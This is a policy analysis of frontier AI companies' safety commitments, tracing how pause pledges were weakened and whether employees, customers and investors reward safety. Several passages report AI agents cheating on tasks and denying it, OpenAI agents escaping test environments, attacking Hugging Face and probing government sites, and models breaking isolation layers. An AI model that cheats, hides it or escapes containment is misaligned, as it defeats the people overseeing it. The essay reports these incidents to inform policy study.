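| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models in the test, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cheated in between 16.6 and 44.1 percent of runs.

Google's best and worst models are almost 55 percentage points apart, while its best is only about 7 points behind OpenAI's best. Google evidently knows how to build an agent that rarely cheats, so a failure to learn from rivals can't be the only reason Gemini 3.8 Flash scored badly. The result might be because Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, or because this one belongs to an earlier generation than Gemini 4. Anthropic's scores also vary a lot, from 14.1 percent for Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5.

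The results do show that these companies share no effective minimum standard for this behavior. None of the nine elements that METR looked for in safety frameworks limits how often a model may cheat. A company could follow a framework with all nine elements and still sell an agent that cheats in most of Gray Swan's runs.

The table is not a general ranking of safety. Google's newest models were among the strongest when Gray Swan tested whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The margins of error are also wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to Gemini 4 Neon's measured rate. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

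A low score also depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on hacking tasks and counted a model as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the limits of the task. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI treats its figures as minimums because the AI system it used to spot cheating may have missed some cases.

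Customers have reason to want agents that don't cheat, so competition should be good at fixing this fault. One set of results can't show whether it is. If the race to the top works here, the worst models' cheating rates should move toward OpenAI's over the next few rounds of testing, including those of the cheap models that companies sell in large numbers. If these models stay far behind on a fault that customers dislike, there is less reason to expect competition to spread protections that customers barely notice.

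## What happened to commitments when they became costly

While its models are far from dangerous, a developer gives up nothing by promising to pause. By late 2024 the leading models were getting closer to being dangerous, and over the next eighteen months their developers rewrote their safety frameworks. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. They did so at different times and for different reasons.

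### Changes before 2026

Anthropic loosened its own policy in October 2024, thirteen months after publishing it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company extended the maximum interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, because three months had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. It dropped the sixfold safety margin, which it couldn't measure. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for ASL-3 protections.

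These changes look like reasonable corrections to a first draft, but a change to the clause about competitors mattered more. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

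Google DeepMind added a vaguer condition in February 2025, when it wrote that its use of the protections in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI followed in April. Its first framework, from 2023, had a simple rule: OpenAI could release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after protections, and could develop it further only if the risk was high or lower. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold still needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the next threshold, Critical, needs them during development too. But if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

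- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI admits publicly that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's, and it shares information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, but a less noticeable passage may matter as much. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. None of the three conditions applies to that judgment. Anthropic ruled out this kind of reasoning in 2023 by excluding rivals' models from its baseline.

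In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that needed the standard. Because of that timing, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it was mistaken or because it was inconvenient to meet.

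xAI published its final framework that August. It set a limit on dishonesty for new models, but a loose one: a model could pass if it lied in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Google DeepMind's third framework, in September, added a threshold for models that are unusually good at manipulating people. SaferAI found some of the revised commitments weaker. Meta's 2025 framework had promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company couldn't reduce the risk. By 2026 the company had retreated on pausing, although its framework had grown more detailed. A framework can evidently become more thorough and less binding at the same time.

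Companies also fell short on the much easier promise to report safety tests when they release a model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Late reports deprive the public of some information, and publishing on time would not have seriously hurt any of these companies. Competitive pressure can therefore weaken even practices that are easy to keep when a launch date is near.

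### Anthropic's rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had publicly promised "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. In the new version, it lists measures the whole industry should take to keep risks low, and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Subject | Before | Since February 2026 |
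|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required protections aren't ready, with an exception for careless rivals | No general promise; delays only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, at the same strength or better |
| Security against theft by governments | Required for more capable future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
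| Models that automate AI research | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | The case is a recommendation for the industry; Anthropic promises specific safety work |
| Overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safety goals | Protections tied to thresholds | A public Roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

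Under the Roadmap, Anthropic now risks embarrassment rather than a pause if it falls short. It sets goals, reports whether it has met them, and promises to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. One goal is to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by insiders and other problems. Anthropic says that by April 2026 it had met two goals, by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Neither is a severe test, since starting a project is much easier than getting results from it.

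If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and protections with its competitors' and describe what it has done to get governments to act. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The old exception for careless rivals had no such procedure.

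Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with its references to hacking. Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, point out that the company gave no explanation. Within months, hacking was the danger that worried Anthropic most, and the company was restricting access to Mythos because of the model's hacking ability.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the old policy's next targets were out of reach. People generally understood the policy to require protection against government-backed thieves once models became capable enough, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that would happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models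 so heavily that the effect would be similar. The think tank RAND had concluded that the highest level of security it describes is not currently possible.

Unattainable targets didn't make staff work harder. Preparing for ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but Karnofsky thought the only options for ASL-4 were to gamble on long shots or to make small improvements and hope the requirement didn't arrive soon. He compares this to a five-kilometer race, which he would run faster by trying to beat his own record than by trying to set a world record.

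Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop training, so everyone had a strong reason to conclude that no model had. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. That pressure was growing because it was getting harder to show that a model was below a threshold. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic published a notice concluding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. The notice admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

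Karnofsky's third reason is what he calls the "grey zone", in which a company can't show whether the risk from a model is low or high. He expects models to stay there for a long time. The original idea assumed that tests would reveal a fairly clear point at which a company could stop and persuade governments to stop everyone else. But a company that pauses in the grey zone has no convincing evidence to show governments. He fears that it would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

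He has also changed his mind about how a race to the top works. He used to think companies would compete over their written policies, and that stronger policies would make them behave better. He now expects companies to adopt loose policies. He thinks a few companies with committed staff will do good work under them, and the rest will copy the parts of that work that outsiders can see. On this view, dropping the pause commitment removes very little that rivals would have copied.

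### Replies to Karnofsky

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception for careless rivals, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, whether or not that was true. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

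Williams and Freund are still worried that Anthropic will now release models with unacceptable risks. They also point out that its starting point has changed. Anthropic used to start with strong protections and lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. It now starts with weaker protections and adds stronger ones if rivals have them or if it has a clear lead. In theory, the two rules could lead to the same protections, but when nobody knows exactly what rivals are doing, the starting point will often decide the outcome. Williams and Freund suggest easy promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of ability.

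Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), is much angrier, although he also thinks it better to abandon a promise openly than to break it quietly later. He objects that Anthropic benefited from a promise it wasn't going to keep. When a critic said in 2023 that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused him of not reading it. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some people took jobs at Anthropic, or stopped criticizing it, partly because of such assurances. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, later conceded that he and many colleagues made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgment.

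Mowshowitz also thinks Karnofsky has misunderstood how promises work. Karnofsky is frustrated that people treat any loosening of the RSP as dishonorable. Mowshowitz answers that the prospect of this public anger was all that enforced the promise, since no court could make Anthropic pause. He now reads Anthropic's remaining commitments as statements of intent. He has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost to itself.

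Karnofsky's account of the distorted risk assessments supports his critics on one point, that Anthropic gave up something real when it dropped the pause commitment. If the commitment had been empty, nobody at Anthropic would have felt pressure to find that a model was below the threshold. The pressure suggests that staff took the promise seriously and that it could have constrained the company. However, a commitment that makes people less honest about danger may do more harm than good. Any rival considering a pause commitment also now knows that Anthropic, which originated the practice, has said that keeping one is impractical.

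### From March to November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and not all in the same direction. The April versions added a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" even where the policy didn't require it, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a capable team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The threshold is now harder to cross in one respect, because the model has to be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists, but easier in another, because the weapon need only be about as bad as COVID-19.

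Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) requires a completely unredacted Risk Report to go to at least 200 employees, where it previously had to go to all regular staff. It also redefined the threshold for automated AI research. A company now crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

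Doubling here means making two years of progress in one year. Suppose computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two normal years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if that gain happens in a single year. The doubling counts if Anthropic observes it or expects it.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. Under the old policy, a similar announcement would probably have required Anthropic to have security against government-backed thieves, pause, or publicly invoke the exception for careless rivals. Under version 3.4, the announcement did not trigger an automatic pause. Anthropic is instead supposed to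 pursue its security research and logging, examine its models for dangerous tendencies, and get better at breaking its own safeguards. An outside reviewer must also examine any Risk Report on such models if Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

This supports Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic can be more candid when an admission doesn't force it to stop. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, without waiting for proof. But the change hasn't made its reports reliable enough to accept without checking. Earlier that month, METR judged that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated how much its progress was accelerating. METR had seen internal data for its own assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

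Meeting the threshold also triggers Anthropic's promises about competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. In the most likely situation, several rivals are close behind and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic has promised no delay in that case, so one such rival can release it from its strongest commitment.

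### How competitor-contingent clauses move the common standard

Some safety commitments depend on what competitors do, and these can weaken or strengthen a developer's protections. OpenAI's clause lets it lower its protections toward those of a careless rival, provided they stay above the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 clause allowed the same without that condition. Meta's old "uniquely enable" test could have a similar effect. Anthropic's 2026 promise to match a rival's better protections can strengthen its own, although Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to keep that promise.

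Suppose company A's protections rate 8 out of 10 and company B's rate 4. A downward clause lets A drop to 5, one point above B. An upward clause makes B match A's 8 if the cost is similar.

| Clauses in force | A ends at | B ends at | Weaker of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| A has a downward clause and uses it | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B has an upward clause, and matching costs it about what A paid | 8 | 8 | 8 |
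| B has an upward clause, but matching would cost it twice as much | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| A has a downward clause, B an upward one, and B moves first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A has a downward clause, B an upward one, and A moves first | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The downward clause doesn't affect the weaker company, B, but it removes three points of protection at the stronger one, A. Because A must stay above B, the clause can't start a downward spiral. Even if B had such a clause too, B couldn't use it, since A's protections would still be better. If A only had to equal B, it could fall to 4, and the clause wouldn't reward B for improving.

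An upward clause raises the common standard only when the weaker company has one. Anthropic's promise therefore helps mainly in areas where Anthropic is behind, such as outside testing. The same promise would do more good at xAI, which has more to copy. The last two rows also show why speed matters. If a careful company uses its exception quickly, it lowers the target everyone else has promised to match.

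A developer may not know what protections a rival has. Karnofsky says Anthropic limited its competitor commitments because it might otherwise have to stop for lack of evidence about a rival, even when nobody thought stopping was a good idea. The same lack of information should make OpenAI's clause hard to use, since OpenAI has promised to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are worse.

### Did others weaken because Anthropic did?

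| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its protections if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Protections may depend on what other developers do |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May lower its safeguards toward a careless rival's, but must stay above them |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
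| August 2025 | xAI | Final framework |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Third framework |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the general pause commitment |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, Meta | New versions |

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite came too late to influence what OpenAI, xAI or Google DeepMind did in 2025. If they were following Anthropic, they were following its October 2024 exception clause, which preceded OpenAI's by six months. OpenAI's clause has a similar trigger and also requires a public admission. But METR had recommended this kind of exception to every developer in 2023, so both companies may have been following METR's advice. OpenAI also made a small improvement by adding a condition that Anthropic's clause lacked.

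The evidence that Anthropic influenced other developers is stronger after February 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta issued new frameworks within about two months, and that July the Future of Life Institute included both in its finding about weaker pledges. Williams and Freund had warned in March that other companies might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything like Risk Reports. But two months is a short time for a large company to rewrite and approve a safety policy, and both companies faced the same competition and approaching laws as Anthropic. Nobody at either company has said publicly that Anthropic's retreat made theirs easier.

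The dates fit a common cause better than companies copying one another. As models approached the thresholds, every company found that its early promises might soon delay a product, and most loosened them. Anthropic kept its general pause commitment longer than its critics might have expected, but it had also been early to write down the conditions under which it could drop the commitment.

### OpenAI's pauses

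Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he didn't believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of this sort of policy. OpenAI paused some of its training twice that year.

The first pause came after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There was also early evidence that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and work on products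 continued.

OpenAI said the changes came at great cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, which OpenAI won't pass on to customers. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. These sums are small for OpenAI, but the delay to its largest run may have mattered more. Fortune (2026) reports that in early September OpenAI began releasing Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity.

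Later that month OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI did so hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again.

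OpenAI resumed training about four weeks later. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" for training, with several layers of isolation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these layers, and the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The pause therefore let OpenAI do safety work that it could hardly have done as quickly while training continued.

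A commenter in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* suspects that the first pause was an excuse for disappointing finances. That is possible, but OpenAI could have chosen an excuse that didn't remind investors that its agents had attacked another company. A better reason for caution about the pause is that OpenAI stopped only after its models had caused public incidents. By then it had strong self-interested reasons to fix the problem, including angry officials and the risk of further damage to its own systems. The original RSP promised to pause before anyone was hurt, for example because a model might help a stranger make a weapon. That kind of pause would be much harder to justify to shareholders.

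The pauses show that a leading developer can stop part of its training for several weeks without losing its place at the frontier, which weakens the argument that any unilateral pause is ruinous. However, they provide little evidence about the effects of a pause lasting years, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old security targets might require. The first pause also didn't spread to Anthropic, the company most associated with the idea, which said it didn't need to slow down.

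### Pausing if everyone does

While companies were dropping their promises to pause alone, Hassabis and Anthropic endorsed pausing on condition that their competitors stopped too, Hassabis in January 2026 and Anthropic in June.

Such statements have value beyond public relations, because governments can learn from them that these companies might accept a rule they won't impose on themselves. But the statements can't start a pause. In Granovetter's terms, a developer that will pause only after all nine of its competitors do has a threshold of nine. If all ten developers have that threshold, none of them pauses, even though each would be content with a pause that included everyone.

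An agreement that takes effect only when all ten companies have signed would mean that no company had to pause first. It would still need a way to check that each signatory had stopped, and all ten would have to prefer a pause to a race. Karnofsky doubts that all ten would, because he thinks some companies just behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as a chance to overtake it. One such company among the ten would keep the pause from starting, even if the other nine were sincere.

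## Whether employees, customers, investors and insurers reward safety

A company needs a reason to keep a costly safeguard after its rivals have dropped theirs. Conscience may be enough for some managers. For the rest, the benefits and penalties in the adoption condition have to come from people who can help or hurt the business, chiefly its employees, customers, investors and insurers.

### Employees

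Few people can do frontier AI research, and many of them could work at any leading developer. A researcher who fears a catastrophe may turn down a careless company or ask it for more money. If 50 such people each want an extra $2 million a year, carelessness costs the company $100 million a year. But if the company can find equally good researchers who don't share the worry, it pays nothing extra.

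SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. It also found that engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

Amodei's theory predicts this pattern, but safety is only one possible reason for it. People are slow to leave a company while their shares are multiplying in value. Google DeepMind kept its staff almost as well as Anthropic, although the Future of Life Institute gives it a lower safety grade.

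Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. People who join Anthropic for its reputation for safety can also leave. The State of AI describes an employee named Coxon who joined in 2026 for that reason and has since resigned. He called the company's safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

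Departures like Leike's punish a careless company, but they may also make it more careless. Suppose two companies each employ 100 people who push for safety, and managers at each give in when at least 60 of them ask for something. If 50 move from one company to the other, the new employer has 150 and the old one has 50, too few to make its managers give in. Amodei's theory relies on people who stay as well as people who leave.

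Arguing from inside a company can be risky. On 1 October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported OpenAI's first account of why it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups denying any wrongdoing.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It didn't say publicly what the researchers had shared.

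Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes a letter from three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter also says the company's communications about the dismissals left former colleagues "afraid to speak".

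Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company has good reasons to guard some information, including details that would help someone attack its systems. But companies learn safety practices from each other partly through people with jobs like Balesni's. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, a cautious employee who isn't sure what they're allowed to share may now say less to METR or to researchers at Anthropic.

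Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public, describes a special class of stock that gives employees a vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So employees could use their votes to help weaken an outside check on the company. Those who own ordinary shares would also lose money if a long delay lowered the share price.

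Employees seem more likely than customers, investors or insurers to reward protection against catastrophe. Some chose their employer for its safety work, and employees can see whether the company does the work it advertises. Their influence depends on whether managers need them more than they need the next release, and a researcher who is easy to replace has little bargaining power.

### Customers

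Business customers mostly want a model that does the job, keeps their data private and stays within budget. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers about how they chose models and found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. But buyers who ask about security usually want to know whether their own information is safe. Some of the controls that protect customer data also help prevent theft of a model's weights, so customers may unintentionally give developers a reason to guard against it. They have much less reason to ask about filters that block weapons advice.

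Customers notice when a safeguard interrupts them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (September 2026) compared how the two companies introduced new models. OpenAI warned that safeguards on Astra might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic advertised 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60 percent fewer on cybersecurity.

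An 85 percent cut in blocked questions could mean that Anthropic had built a better filter or a weaker one. In an invented example, users ask a million biology questions, 10 of which are dangerous. The old filter blocks 10,000 questions and catches 9 of the 10. A better filter might block only 1,500 and still catch 9, while a weaker one might block 1,500 and catch 4. A hospital using the model would be equally pleased with either new filter because it never asks the dangerous questions, and Anthropic would earn the same money from both.

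Competition can still help, because it gives developers a strong reason to stop their filters from blocking harmless questions, and a filter that rarely annoys users is easier for rivals to adopt. But someone other than the customer has to check that the filter still blocks dangerous questions, as outside testers such as FAR.AI and SecureBio do.

Some buyers have moved to developers that publish very little about safety. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. The chairs found that American companies large and small were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, easy to customize and perform well. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool.

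The choice is reasonable for many of these companies. A chatbot that answers questions about a late dinner doesn't need strong protection against biological weapons advice, and a company that runs the model on its own computers doesn't have to send customers' data to the developer. But the developer gets the revenue and attention whether or not it has guarded against the model's more dangerous uses. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, wonders whether competition from such models will lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink some of their guardrails (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

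### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic made its largest public sacrifice for a principle in a dispute with a customer, the Pentagon. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

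Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but downloads of the Claude app rose after the dispute. The whole contract would have equaled about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. The designation could hurt more, because it may deter other buyers. Anthropic warned investors that, however the lawsuit ends, customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

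The episode is decent evidence that a developer can refuse a powerful customer and keep growing. It also supports Amodei's claim that the public sometimes favors a company for its principles. But Anthropic's refusal was easy to understand and widely covered in the news. A person can download an app to protest surveillance without knowing anything about its developer's safety framework. Downloads also don't show how long people kept using the app or whether they paid.

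A rival could draw the opposite lesson, that refusing the government on principle can get a company blacklisted. The additional downloads came from some of the smallest buyers, and they would do little to make up for losing the largest buyer if a company depended more on federal contracts than Anthropic does.

Anthropic's weaker periods seem to have more ordinary causes. Mowshowitz thinks its third-quarter growth was disappointing by its own standards, and mainly blames the practical quality of its models compared with OpenAI's. He mentions that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, a careful developer that falls behind on quality loses business fairly quickly.

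### What investors can gain or lose from safety

Investors have some reason to pay for safety, because a disaster could destroy their company's value, and they have more reason as the company grows. In the earlier example, a safeguard against a $1 trillion disaster was worth at most $5 million to the shareholders of a $50 billion company. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November. Its shareholders could in principle lose the whole $1 trillion, so the same safeguard would be worth $100 million to them, as much as it is to society.

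That reasoning assumes that courts could trace the disaster to Anthropic and make it pay. It also fails for damage beyond the company's value, such as the deaths of most of humanity. Still, success gives a leading developer more to lose, which is a point in favor of the race to the top. A small holdout has little to lose, and investors with shares in both companies might prefer that the holdout take the gamble, since their loss there is limited.

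Investors do react to some failures. In February 2023, an advertisement showed Google's Bard chatbot giving a wrong answer about a telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. The error hadn't hurt anyone, but investors seem to have feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft. The fall therefore gave managers a reason to make a better product, and possibly to work faster.

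### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic devoted about 90 pages of its S-1, nearly a third of the document, to risks. It told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and conceded that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

The State of AI points out that these warnings are more credible than a speech because companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. It adds that talking about existential risk had previously had few downsides for Anthropic and had helped its brand. But securities law mainly rewards a company for disclosing a risk. A shareholder who bought after reading the warning will find it harder to claim they weren't told of the danger, whether or not Anthropic did anything to reduce it.

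Anthropic is fairly open in its IPO filing about the conflict between safety and growth. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company says its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. It admits that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Mowshowitz thinks the company still played down the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

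He also reads the core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. This complicates the idea that investors will punish a company for approaching a danger, because the ability that calls for stronger protections is also a large part of what shareholders are paying for. When Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, an investor could read the news as a growth forecast even if a safety researcher could read it as a warning.

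### Who could make Anthropic accept a loss

Shareholders of ordinary companies may replace managers who give up profits. Anthropic has tried to reduce this pressure by organizing as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

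Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain to Ortutay how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors would have failed in their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer, but they can also misuse that freedom, because "public benefit" is much harder to measure than profit.

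The law allows Anthropic's directors to put safety first, so the next thing to know is who picks the directors.

| Board seats | Who chooses |
|---|---|
| Three | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake |
| Three | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1 percent of the vote |
| One | The trust nominates someone, but a committee that the founders will probably control must agree |

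Suppose the trust wants to delay a model and the founders don't. The trust's three directors vote for the delay, the founders' three vote against it, and the seventh director decides. Neither side can fill that seat alone, so the trust can count on only three of the seven votes. Gadinis adds that the trust can't make everyday decisions. If it dislikes what directors do, it has to go through the effort of removing them, and it may not be able to remove a majority.

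Outside investors have even less power to insist on safety. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, so no shareholder proposal can pass if they oppose it. An investor could try to enforce the trust's terms in court. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the investor would need to hold at least 10 percent of the votes, excluding those of the trust and the founders' special share, for a year before the case and throughout it. Even if half of Anthropic's shares carried no vote, a stake that size would have cost nearly $90 billion at the first day's closing price.

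Founders control most of the votes at Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, so other shareholders can embarrass managers but can't overrule them. Microsoft has no controlling founder. In December 2023, about a fifth of the votes at its annual meeting supported a proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. That was enough support for managers to notice, but misinformation is a reputational problem that investors already understood, and a report wouldn't have stopped a release.

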